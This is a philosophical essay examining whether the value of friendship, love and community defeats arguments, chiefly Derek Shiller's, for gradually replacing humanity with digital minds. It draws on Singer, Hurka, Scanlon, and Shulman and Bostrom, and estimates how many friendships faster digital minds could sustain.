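# Friendship, love and community in arguments for replacing humanity with digital minds

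## The argument for replacing humanity with digital minds

A digital mind is a conscious mind that runs on computer hardware. Nobody yet knows whether such minds are possible, but several philosophers have assumed they are and asked what would follow. One proposed answer, the replacement argument, is that humanity should give way to digital minds if they could live much better lives than humans on fewer resources. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, defends a nonviolent version in which human generations gradually come to an end and leave the planet to artificial successors.

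Friendship and love seem to pose a problem for the idea of replacing humanity with digital minds. Parents would not trade their child for a happier one, and a new friend does not make up for one who has died. Many philosophers who write about well-being count friendship, love and membership of a community among the things that are good in themselves. These are relational goods, which exist only in a relationship between two or more beings, and their value seems to depend on particular people in a way that the value of pleasure does not. How serious this problem is depends on the details of the argument for replacement. Moral philosophers worked out the basic form of that argument in a debate about farm animals.

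### Replaceability

In 1896 the British essayist Leslie Stephen remarked that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without bacon eaters there would be no pigs. Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*. Killing a pig takes away the pleasure it would have had. But if the farmer then breeds another pig that lives just as pleasantly and would not otherwise have existed, the second pig's pleasure makes up for the loss.

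For a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible amount of well-being, the argument depends on whose well-being counts. On what Singer calls the total view, it is good to increase total well-being even by creating beings who would not otherwise exist. The prior-existence view counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever one decides. A utilitarian who holds the total view and takes pleasure to be the only good has to accept that sentient beings are replaceable, since they then matter because pleasure occurs in them. Singer compares them to receptacles, one of which may break without loss if its contents pass to another. He warns against taking the comparison too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a conscious being.

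Singer also saw that if it is good to create happy lives, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can. A meat eater who relies on Stephen's point therefore seems to have to replace almost all human beings with a much larger number of small happy animals. Singer meant this as a problem for the meat eater. The replacement argument has the same structure, with digital minds in place of the small animals, but its defenders have an easier task because they suppose that digital minds could have whatever makes a person's life worth more than a small animal's.

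One might escape the argument by adopting the prior-existence view, which counts only those who will exist whatever we choose. Singer thinks this view has unacceptable implications, and adapts a case from Derek Parfit to show it. Suppose that people go on burning cheap fuel, doing great harm to later centuries. Their choice affects who meets and has children with whom, so the people who live in the damaged world would never have existed under a more frugal policy. Provided that their lives are still worth living, they are no worse off. On the prior-existence view, nobody would have a complaint, yet the choice seems plainly wrong. Singer concludes that when we judge a choice, we must sometimes consider how good life would have been for people who, because of that choice, will never exist.

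Singer did try to exempt persons from replaceability. A being who sees herself as existing over time may want to go on living, and the birth of someone else does not satisfy that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's desires can outweigh hers, then new desires created to replace hers should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. People do not make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. On this view, creating a desire counts as a negative, and satisfying it only cancels that negative. Singer admits that this implies it would have been better if nobody had ever existed, since everyone has some unsatisfied desires. To avoid that result, he adds a kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences, and he lists love and friendship among the possible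 examples.

Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition undoes the defence. If the preference-independent value in a new life can outweigh the frustrations in that life, then enough of this value, spread over enough new lives, can outweigh one living person's wish to stay alive. If it can never outweigh a frustrated desire, then it is wrong to have children. McMahan thinks that whether persons are replaceable under utilitarianism depends on the form of the utilitarian's reasons, not on her theory of the good. Impersonal reasons, which concern how much good there is regardless of whose life it occurs in, make persons replaceable. Reasons that concern only making particular individuals better or worse off do not. McMahan himself rejects utilitarianism and relies on a moral constraint against killing, which he thinks is strong enough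 that nobody is replaceable in practice. That constraint protects living people but does little for the human generations not yet conceived, which Shiller proposes to do without.

### Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis

Shiller begins with two assumptions. One is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish. These ways include consciousness, emotion, creativity, free will in whatever sense humans have it, and the ability to take part in personal relationships. He adds that such creatures could fall in love. He does not try to prove that they would be conscious, but a footnote briefly argues that a structure of artificial neurons that functioned like natural ones would act as a person does, which would make it hard to deny that it had experiences.

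His other assumption is that designers could fairly easily leave out the traits that spoil human lives. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors survive, even at the expense of their well-being. So people age, want things they cannot have, act against their own interests and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no reason why every intelligent being should share these faults. Artificial creatures could be wise, loyal, caring, emotionally stable and never ill.

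Shiller's moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle: where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who the members of those generations will be. He argues for it from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, on which people should not improve their own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations. Most people accept this about global warming. They might still reject the positive principle on the grounds that harming is worse than failing to help, but a choice that settles who will exist harms no particular future person. It only selects between a population with more well-being and a different one with less, and Shiller takes a reason against choosing less to be equally a reason for choosing more. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the far future,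 so hardly any would be permissible if those effects counted and the good ones did not.

With a claim about resources the argument is complete. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives.
2. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are finite, and they would yield more well-being if people spent them on such creatures than if they spent them on human beings.
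3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, whoever the members of those generations turn out to be.
4. Humanity could come to an end gradually, at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. So, once it is possible, people should bring about the extinction of humanity and devote the resources to the artificial creatures.

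Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. Humanity would end by generational replacement or a gradual decline in numbers, not by suicide, and the thesis does not justify forcing this on anyone. A right to reproductive autonomy may still allow people to have human children. Shiller claims only that extinction would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, and leaves open whether it would be a duty.

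There is some reason to doubt the step from better lives to more lives. In Parfit's cases, which give the moral premise much of its appeal, the number of people is fixed, and only who they are and how well they live vary. McMahan makes this point against Singer, whose replacements involve creating someone where nobody would otherwise have existed. A one-for-one version of Shiller's proposal, in which an artificial child replaces each human child, stays close to Parfit's cases. If the land and energy saved are used to create additional minds, those cases no longer support the proposal, and its defender needs a separate argument that additional good lives make the world better.

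An obvious alternative to replacement is to improve human beings, but Shiller argues that this would be harder than starting afresh. Nobody designed the human body for easy repair, genes interact with the environment in complex ways, and removing one fault may create a worse one elsewhere. He also thinks that artificial intelligence is advancing faster than psychology, but this may not favour replacement as much as he supposes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect the technology for greatly improving human happiness to arrive shortly before or after mature machine intelligence, although they too think that remaking an existing human psyche could take more resources, and could destroy things that people value about themselves. Shiller's stronger point is that even a perfected human being would need food, farmland and room to live, while a digital mind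 might need none of these.

He answers two more objections similarly. If some imperfection makes lives better, designers can build it in, and if variety matters, artificial creatures can be more varied than humans.

Shiller allows that a reader may take the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its own premises by showing what they lead to. Such a reader can deny that anyone could create artificial minds or know that they had. She can hold that present people owe very little to future generations, which Shiller regards as extreme, or that humans have some irreplaceable value. Shiller finds it hard to see what this value might be, and he dismisses naturalness as ad hoc. He does not consider friendship and love here, presumably because he has already assumed that the artificial creatures would have them.

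### Recent defenders of succession

Other people have lately welcomed the idea that AI will succeed humanity, mostly on different grounds. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He argued that no single body governs humanity, that researchers will find out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should be proud of this, and he wants any change to be voluntary. He took the same position in *The future of AI* (Sutton 2026), a talk in Los Angeles whose abstract recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The economist Robin Hanson, in the blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*,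 regards advanced AIs as especially worthy descendants because they inherit so much of human culture.

In these arguments, neither Sutton nor Hanson claims that AIs would have better lives than humans. Sutton's four steps, if sound, would show that succession is coming, and he accepts that it could turn out badly. Hanson judges a descendant's worth largely by how much it inherits and how widely it is likely to spread. A person could accept both arguments and still think replacing humanity would be a loss. Friendship and love are a test of Shiller's argument because it, unlike theirs, depends on how good the AIs' lives would be.

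Such views are now called "AI successionism", but the label is loose. The post *Against Against Handover*, on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reserves it for the belief that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or trample on their interests, and separates this from putting trustworthy AIs in charge for humanity's own good. Shiller's thesis fits neither description, because he rules out force but still wants humanity to end. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group who want posthuman successors to be transformed versions of human beings, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. The replacement argument is about new minds, so uploading existing people is a different proposal.

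### More well-being, whatever well-being is

Shiller does not choose between the three kinds of theory of well-being that philosophers commonly distinguish. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On objective list theories, several things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

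The argument can use different theories of well-being. Suppose there is a fixed stock of resources *R*, of which humans receive *x* and digital minds receive the rest. If each unit of resources yields *h* units of well-being in human lives and *d* units in digital ones, total well-being is *hx* + *d*(*R* − *x*). When *d* is greater than *h*, this total is largest if *x* is zero. The choice of theory affects this result only by changing which of *h* and *d* is larger.

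Shulman and Bostrom go through theories of well-being and conclude that digital minds do better than humans on each. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". Some of its advantages would count on almost any theory. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could also let a digital mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

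Other advantages are specific to one theory of well-being. On hedonism, Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection would tend to make pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Engineers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst pains. On desire theories, a digital mind could have a desire that is very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars. Many desire theorists would deny that satisfying such a desire makes a life better, so Shulman and Bostrom add that a digital mind could also have the ordinary human desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. On objective list theories, knowledge and virtue could reach superhuman levels, and they expect the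 same of friendship.

None of these figures is a measurement. Nobody knows how many resources a computer would need to run a conscious mind, or which computations, if any, would be enough, so the claim that *d* exceeds *h* remains a conjecture. Its strength is that it could turn out true in many independent ways. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend replacement. They favour a compromise in which digital minds might receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, which could still leave humans very rich. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything, so the argument supports extinction only if one insists on gaining the last 0.01%. Shiller could also accept a few small human communities.

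### Where friendship and love come in

An hour of pleasure seems to be worth the same whoever has it, so a hedonist has little reason to object to moving pleasure from humans to digital minds. Friendship, however, is always with a particular person. If a friendship is good partly because it is with that person, a better friendship elsewhere does not replace it. Objective list theories, which can count friendship as good in itself, therefore appear to offer a way to resist the argument for replacement.

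Putting friendship on the list does not by itself stop the argument, though. Singer listed love and friendship among the values that do not depend on anyone's preferences, and such values can occur in anybody's life. A theorist can count friendship in *h* and *d* as easily as pleasure. To stop the argument, she has to find something in relational goods that undermines one of its steps, and there are three places to look.

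Shiller assumes that digital minds could have relational goods such as friendship and love. Someone might object that a being whose designers chose its affections cannot really love. Even if that were right, it would not be enough to defeat the argument for replacement. Digital lives without friendship might still contain so much pleasure and knowledge that they would be better overall than human lives, unless friendship matters a great deal compared with other goods.

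If digital minds could have these goods, would a world with more friendship and love be better? This is a question for population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes in which different beings or different numbers of beings exist. The sum above is additive because it counts each good separately and gives the millionth friendship as much weight as the first. Someone who thinks the value of a world depends on how its goods combine can reject the sum and still agree that each digital friendship is as good as a human one.

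The bonds people already have may give them reasons that a sum of well-being leaves out. A father who saves his drowning daughter instead of a stranger with better prospects makes no mistake. His reason is agent-relative, meaning it holds for him because of his relation to her. Such reasons could enter Shiller's argument through the condition that the loss to present people be comparatively small, if losing what they love is part of that loss. They could also stand outside the calculation, as reasons that no amount of well-being elsewhere would cancel. Either way, an objection based on them has to account for the fact that Shiller's extinction is gradual, so nobody has to lose a living friend or child to it.

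## What makes friendship and love good

If friendship belongs on an objective list of goods, then a person with a close friend is better off than a person without one whose life is equally pleasant and successful. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such goods require success by some external standard, and do not depend only on what the person feels and believes. A woman who wrongly believes she has a loyal friend lacks the good she thinks she has.

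### Lists and explanations

The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship (which he also calls sociability), practical reasonableness and religion. He regards them all as self-evident and equally basic. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* explains that "self-evident" here means that people can see on deep reflection that these things are good, not that this is obvious.

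*The Elements of Well-Being* credits Parfit with naming the objective list theory. Parfit's own tentative list, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), includes moral goodness, rational activity, knowledge, the awareness of beauty, and having children and being a good parent. It doesn't mention friendship, but parenthood is a relational good, and Parfit also suggested that mutual love might be good for someone who strongly wants it. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) lists "loving relationships" instead of friendship.

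None of these lists assigns weights to its items. Fletcher deliberately leaves open how important each item is, and the philosopher Christopher Heathwood notes that a complete theory would need principles for comparing the items. Without such principles, nobody can use a list to decide whether a digital life full of pleasure but without friends would be better than a human life with less pleasure and several friends.

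Fletcher also separates theories that list goods from theories that explain why something is good. He compares them to the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the divine command theory, which is meant to explain what makes an action wrong. Desire theory is explanatory, because under it things are good for a person if and because she wants them. Objective list theories enumerate goods, and so does hedonism, which amounts to a list with one item. Aristotle did both, since he named the parts of a good human life and connected them with the human function. A critic may find an unexplained list arbitrary. Fletcher answers that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist has little to offer when asked why pleasure is good.

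This is a fair defence of the lists, but an unexplained list does not settle for whom its items are good, and that matters for the replacement argument. If desire explains the value of friendship, then friendship is good for any being that wants friends, and designers could create minds that do not want friends and are no worse off without them. If human nature explains it, the answer is less clear. *The New Natural Law Theory*, from Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism, describes the basic goods, including friendship, as aspects of human flourishing, and we would then have to ask what flourishing is for a digital mind.

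In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, Finnis treats friendly relations as desirable "for oneself and anyone else". He thinks that certain capacities, which humans have and other animals lack, help us see who these others are, and he describes the others as "persons, human beings". These terms cover the same beings only as long as there are no digital persons. If the capacities matter most, Shiller's artificial creatures would seem to count as "anyone else" too.

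### The experience machine

The best-known argument that friendship is more than a source of pleasure comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was happening. Nozick thought we have reason not to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

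If pleasure were the only good, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with plugging into an experience machine. An objective list theorist can explain it easily. According to Fletcher's *Objective List Theories*, life inside the machine lacks the achievement and friendship that life outside it contains.

The example does not isolate friendship, however, because the machine also takes away achievement, knowledge and most contact with reality. Fletcher's own, more precise test for whether something belongs on a list is to imagine two people with identical goods, except that one has a friendship the other lacks, and to ask whether they are equally well off. Suppose two women live ordinary lives outside any machine, and each has a devoted companion, but one companion is a person and the other is a mindless puppet that follows a script so well that its owner never suspects. If the woman with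 the real companion seems better off, friendship has some value beyond the experience of having it.

A hedonist can reply that the other woman's life cannot be made worse by something she never discovers, and that our unease comes from imagining the moment she finds out. Fletcher admits that judgments about such cases are only evidence that can be overturned, since people may be thinking of the useful things friends do. Still, many people would feel the difference even if they were certain she would never find out, and the hedonist has to dismiss that reaction as a mistake.

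Nozick's experience machine lacks another mind, and friendship needs one whether or not it involves flesh or physical space. Two conscious digital minds who meet in a virtual world each have real company, but a digital mind among mindless characters would be as alone as the woman floating in Nozick's machine. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that virtual reality could satisfy desires for love and social connection at little cost leaves open whether the companions would have minds. Mindless characters might take few resources to run, but they would supply only the experience of love. A real friend requires the resources to run a second mind, though that mind would also benefit from the friendship.

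### What a friendship requires

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that friends must wish each other well and know of each other's goodwill. He distinguishes friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* notes a difficulty with the first two, since someone who helps a friend only for what she gets out of it does not seem to care about him for his own sake. Most recent accounts therefore concentrate on friendships in which the friends care about each other for who they are.

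Philosophers usually start from conditions for friendship close to Aristotle's. Friends have to care about each other, which involves being glad when things go well for the other and helping when they do not. Love is an attitude that one person can have towards another without any return, but the Stanford entry calls unrequited friendship "senseless". Friends also have to know that the goodwill is mutual, so two people who secretly admire each other are not yet friends.

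Friends must also do things together, at least partly for the sake of doing them together. Helping a neighbour build a fence only so that he will paint your house is an exchange rather than an act of friendship. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, describes two people who have read about each other in the newspaper and each now care more about the other's good than about anyone else's. He says they are not friends because they have never met or otherwise dealt with each other.

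The condition that friends care about each other for the other's own sake rules out some pleasant relationships. Hurka says that two people may enjoy spending time together simply because they find each other funny, and neither need care about the other. Philosophers disagree more about intimacy. Laurence Thomas thinks friends create trust by telling each other things they would tell nobody else. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett object that sharing secrets matters less than sharing what one cares about.

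### Where the value lies

Even when a relationship meets all these conditions, it can be unclear what exactly is good about it. The value might lie in each friend's life, in the relationship itself, or in the way each friend responds to the other's worth.

Those who think friendship is valuable because it improves each friend's life can point to what friends do for us. Elizabeth Telfer argues that people become more absorbed in what they do with friends, and so enjoy it more. John Cooper draws two arguments from Aristotle that tie friendship more closely to living well. The first is that people easily deceive themselves, so they can judge their own lives accurately only by seeing themselves in a friend. The second is that people tend to lose interest in difficult moral and intellectual activities unless they share them.

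Cooper's arguments depend on human weaknesses. A mind that did not deceive itself or lose interest would not need friends for these reasons, so its designers could perhaps leave friendship out. A list theorist avoids this conclusion by claiming that friendship improves a life directly. But then friendship improves any life that contains it, including a digital mind's if digital minds can have friends, and its value does not depend on who the friends are.

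Ferdinand Schoeman places the value of friendship in the relationship, claiming that friends become a community "with a being and value of its own" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on friendship). Nozick held a similar view of romantic love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), he thought lovers form a "we", a new entity in the world, by pooling their well-being and giving up the right to make certain decisions alone. Finnis's *Response* (2012) describes a common good of the friends, which brings the individual good of each into a higher viewpoint they can share.

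Critics object that if two people's interests merge, neither can care about the other for the other's own sake, or sacrifice anything for the other. Marilyn Friedman answers by treating the couple as a federation, which acts as one for some purposes while its members remain separate agents. Schoeman's claim has a further problem, because he does not clearly explain why the community has value of its own.

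But if he is right, any two beings who become friends create a valuable community, whether they are humans or digital minds. Every such community is unique, so uniqueness alone does not show that a new one would have less value.

Hurka thinks friendship and love are good because they involve responding fittingly to another person's good. He builds on the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore's idea that loving what is good is itself good. If a friend's happiness is good, then it is also good to want her to be happy, to work for her happiness and to take pleasure in it. Moore had mainly admiration in mind, and the only good quality he really recognised as an object of admiration was a friend's appreciation of beauty. Hurka extends the idea to all aspects of a friend's good, including her pleasure, knowledge, achievements and virtue, and to being pained by what is bad for her.

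The fitting response to another person depends on who they are. Hurka says that from each person's point of view, a friend's happiness has more value than a stranger's similar happiness, so it is fitting to care about it more. The extra value comes from a shared history of doing good, to each other or to outsiders, and perhaps of suffering together. If a person has no such history with a digital mind, its happiness does not call for the same response from them, however great it is.

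Hurka's view provides only a limited objection to the replacement argument. He does not think the priority of present friends is absolute, and he allows that it can be reasonable to leave an unsatisfying relationship in the hope of a much better one. Digital minds could also build up shared histories, which would give their friendships the same extra value from their own points of view. Hurka does not go as far as theories on which nobody could take a loved person's place.

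Part of Hurka's account even favours digital minds. He holds that an attitude such as love is always worth less than its object, and suggests that its value might be a constant fraction of the object's, say a quarter. If so, concern for a friend with ten times as much good in her life is ten times as valuable. A further problem is whether one may add the value of the love to the value of the happiness.

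### Having a friend and being one

T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a person who values friendship will see reasons above all to be loyal, to look after her friends' interests and to spend time with them. She could also try to have more friendships, or to increase the amount of friendship in the world, but these are not the main things we expect of a friend. If she betrayed one friend to make several new ones, we would not say this showed how much she valued friendship. Scanlon uses the example against what he calls the teleological view, which holds that only states of affairs have value and that the only proper response to value is to promote it.

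Hurka agrees that the betrayal is wrong but thinks a teleologist can explain why. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a certain amount of happiness counts, from Ann's point of view, for 10 if it is a stranger's and 40 if it is her friend's. If an attitude is worth a quarter of its object, one stranger's concern for that much happiness in another stranger is worth 2.5. Sacrificing the friend's happiness to bring about such concern among strangers would then be worthwhile only if it produced more than sixteen instances of it.

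This explains why Ann should not betray her friend to help a few strangers become friends, but not why she should refuse if the betrayal would help a very large number. A digital population might contain billions of friendships. Hurka notes that a teleologist can also accept constraints that do not rest on value, such as a rule against lying, and that these may be stronger between friends. When the numbers are that large, Ann's refusal would have to rest on such a constraint.

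Hurka also argues that if Ann's friend is in pain, Ann should mainly want to relieve the pain, not to do what friendship requires. If she thinks mainly about her own friendship when she helps, she is self-indulgent and to that extent a worse friend. Hurka's example of the right priority is Sydney Carton in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves. Carton gives up any future love for her to secure her happiness.

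On this view, how good it is to have a friend is separate from the reasons one has towards that friend. Ann might accept that digital friendships would be as good to have as hers, and still have reasons to protect her own friend that nobody else's friendship could satisfy. But these are reasons to make her friend happy and not to deceive or abandon her. They count against replacement only if it would harm the friend, and they do not show that human friendships must continue after Ann and her friend are dead.

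A more general objection is that friendships should be respected, so it is wrong to destroy one even to create more elsewhere. Hurka says that the teleological view, on which valuable things should only be promoted, may well be false. But he denies that friendship can settle the matter. Since he regards friendship as a response to other valuable things, he thinks we must first know whether those things should be respected or only promoted. If he is right, an opponent of replacement has to defend a general claim about value rather than simply appeal to how friends treat each other.

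### Three hard cases

A man might love a colleague for years without telling her. He is glad when she succeeds and helps her where he can, but she hardly notices him. This is not a friendship, and whether it is love depends on the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on love, Roger Scruton thinks love begins only when two people's interests become one, whereas Nozick requires only the desire to form a "we". If the value of love lies in the relationship, the man's devotion lacks that value. But on Hurka's account, his concern for her good is itself good even though she does not return it.

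Suppose a swindler befriends a widow for her savings, and dies before she finds out. She has had ten years of pleasant company but no real friendship. In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Rice argues that false beliefs and unhealthy relationships do not make a life worse in themselves, but can have bad effects and prevent someone from having the corresponding goods. On that view, the widow missed out on a friendship, but the deception was not a further bad thing in her life. Parfit, however, includes being deceived and being betrayed in his tentative list of bad things. Rice's view seems too mild, since the deceived widow appears worse off than one who spent those years alone and equally content. On Hurka's account, her wish for the swindler's happiness was good, but she was mistaken to care about him more than about a stranger, because the history that would have justified it never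 happened.

The verdict is less clear if the liar comes to care, as when an informer grows fond of the woman he reports on and stops reporting. Each now wishes the other well for the other's own sake, but she does not know who he really is. It seems that she has part of a friendship, and would have more of one if he told her the truth and she forgave him.

Enjoyment matters less than honesty. Two old friends, both ill and short-tempered, may find their weekly visits a strain but keep making them because each is worried about the other. A hedonist would value the visits only if they produced some pleasure or prevented some pain. Fletcher holds that friendship consists partly in positive attitudes, such as affection, so the two would no longer be friends if only habit remained. But while they are still concerned for each other, they have what Hurka considers the central good in friendship,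 which he ranks above pleasure in a friend's company.

Fletcher adds that a good can depend on a person's attitudes without depending on whether she wants it. A hermit who thinks friendship a distraction from God, but is fond of the neighbour who brings him food, may benefit from a friendship he would rather not have. The friendship requires his affection but not his approval. Designers who wanted digital minds to have friendships would therefore have to make them care what happens to one another, not just enjoy one another's company.

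## Could digital minds have more and deeper friendships?

Shulman and Bostrom's case for superhuman friendship takes up two sentences of their paper. They call friendship a complex good, but suggest that it might be reducible to basic constituents such as loyalty, mutual understanding of personalities and interests, and a history of past interaction. Engineers could then recombine these as efficiently as possible, so that digital minds could "perhaps" have more and deeper friendships than humans, over far longer periods.

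Shulman and Bostrom make this suggestion as part of their argument that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. They use this term in place of Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. They distinguish a super-beneficiary from a super-patient, whose interests count for more because its moral status is higher. A super-beneficiary can have the same moral status as a human being but get more out of each unit of energy or hardware. So friendship supports their argument only if digital minds get more from it than humans do for the same resources.

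### Loyalty, understanding and history

Loyalty has an upper limit, since someone who would never deceive or abandon a friend under any pressure is as loyal as anyone can be. Some people come close. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could begin life perfectly motivated to do what is right, so designers could presumably make perfect loyalty common. That would prevent many betrayals, but the best digital friend would be no more loyal than the best human one. Some writers also use "loyalty" to mean giving a friend's good more weight than a stranger's. Loyalties of this kind can conflict, and a mind with ten thousand friends would often have two in need at the same time.

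Friends' understanding of each other has more room to grow. People forget what their friends told them, misread their moods, and may take years to learn what someone is ashamed of. A digital mind might remember every conversation and notice distress in a slight change of wording. Its understanding would be limited by how much there is to know about the friend, so two simple minds would reach the limit quickly, while two complicated ones might never reach it. But more understanding need not make a better friendship. If Laurence Thomas is right about secrets and trust, friends who could read each other's minds would lose something by having nothing left to confide. Cocking and Kennett would see this as less of a loss.

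Digital minds might live for a very long time, which would give friends longer to build a shared history. But length isn't all that matters. Hurka holds that how much extra weight a friend's good has for me depends on facts about our history, such as how closely it involved the two of us and how much good it contained. Forty years of polite lunches may count for less than one winter spent running a relief kitchen together. A shared history also requires friends who remember it and whose characters stay recognisable. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), most existing AI companions, such as the chatbots of Replika and Character.AI, lack the memory and consistency that true friendship with a digital mind would need, though engineers may well fix this.

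### How many friends there is time for

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, has tried to measure how long it takes to make a friend. According to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018), he surveyed 355 adults who had recently moved and 112 first-year students, and compared the hours they had spent with new acquaintances with how close they had become. He estimated that it takes roughly 50 hours to become casual friends, 90 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends. Hours spent working together counted for less. These figures rely on people's own reports. People also seek out those they already like, so some of the time may be a result of closeness rather than its cause.

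Hall's 200 hours are for forming a close friendship. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping one up also takes 200 hours a year, or a little under four hours a week. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, so she could keep up about 29 close friendships if she did nothing else, or about ten if she could spare a third of that time. Hall found some students who spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one good friend, and at that rate three friends would take up all her waking hours. Earlier studies that he drew on put the number of friendships a human brain can handle at about 150, so time would limit the number of close friends well before the brain did.

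Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds running 1,000 times faster than human ones are likely to be possible. Such a mind would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, with 5.84 million waking hours. But if its friends ran at the same speed, each friendship would still take 200 hours of every year it lived, so it would have room for only 29 friends at a time. In general, a mind with *H* waking hours in each year it lives can keep *H*/*h* friends if each friendship takes *h* of those hours, whatever its speed. The faster mind would have about 29,000 friend-years per calendar year, where a friend-year is one year of one close friendship as the friends live it, but no more friendship in each year it lives than it would have at human speed.

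Running digital minds faster does not lower the cost of each friend-year either. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of hardware to rise roughly in line with speed at first, and faster as speeds approach the limits of technology. For the price of one mind running 1,000 times faster, one could therefore run about a thousand minds at human speed, with as many friend-years in total. If digital friendship uses fewer resources than human friendship, it will be because digital minds take fewer resources to sustain.

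A fast mind could have more friends at once if its friends were slow. Suppose a mind running a thousand times faster than a human befriends human beings, and thinks about its other friends while each one finishes a sentence. It would have room for 29,200 human friends, each of whom enjoyed 200 hours of its company a year. But the mind would experience those 200 hours as spread over a thousand years, or twelve minutes a year with each friend, which few people would call a close friendship. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, Theodore falls in love with an operating system, Samantha, who eventually leaves him, explaining that the spaces between words have become infinite. HuffPost's *The Difference of Life in Spike Jonze's 'Her'* attributes the breakup to the different ways they experience time.

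A digital mind that never slept would have 8,760 hours a year, enough for about 44 friends. It could also meet friends in groups, though each would then get less attention. A larger mind that could give its full attention to ten conversations at once might keep 290 friends. This would be an advantage for that mind, but if it needed ten times the hardware, ten ordinary digital minds could have as many friendships in total with the same amount.

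Designers might also try to reduce the hours a friendship takes, but the time friends spend together is part of the good of friendship as well as a requirement for it. Fowers (2025), who builds on Aristotle, says friends must both want this time and spend it for the sake of the friendship. If two old friends could get the effect of a week's walking holiday in ten minutes, with the same trust and fondness at the end, they would still have good reason to take the holiday.

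### Whether more friends make a life better

*The Elements of Well-Being* states an objective list theory on which more friendship means more welfare. Read literally, this means that a thousand friends are better than ten. Aristotle, however, thought that a few friends made for pleasure are enough, as a little seasoning is enough in food, and that the right number of good friends is perhaps the largest number one can share one's life with. He argued that nobody can divide himself among many people, and that it is hard to share closely in the joys and griefs of many friends, since one may have to be happy with one and mourn with another at the same time.

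A larger mind could have more time and attention for friends, but sharing their grief would still limit how many it could have. Suppose each friend has something to mourn on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. With five friends, there is someone to mourn with on about one day in twenty. With 29 friends it is one day in four, and with 300 it is nearly every day. A mind that really shared the sorrows of 300 friends would hardly ever be free of them. If digital lives contained much less to grieve over, as Shiller supposes, a mind could have more friends, but there would still be a limit unless nothing ever went wrong for anyone.

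Friendship may also have diminishing returns. If the value of friendship in a life grew with the square root of the number of friends, a person with 400 friends would get only ten times as much value from friendship as a person with four. Nobody knows the real curve, but it seems clear that a first friend adds more to a life than a thirtieth. Hurka (2019) discusses a related "balancing" structure, in which the relative value of two goods depends on how much of each a life already has. On that view, a mind with hundreds of friends and little knowledge would gain more from study than from another friend.

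Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that do not become bored or sated. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on their paper, David Mathers raises the concern that a being who never tires of one good has little reason to move on to others, and could end up with a great deal of friendship and almost nothing else. Designers could avoid this by giving digital minds a taste for variety, but these minds would then stop seeking new friends at some point, much as people do.

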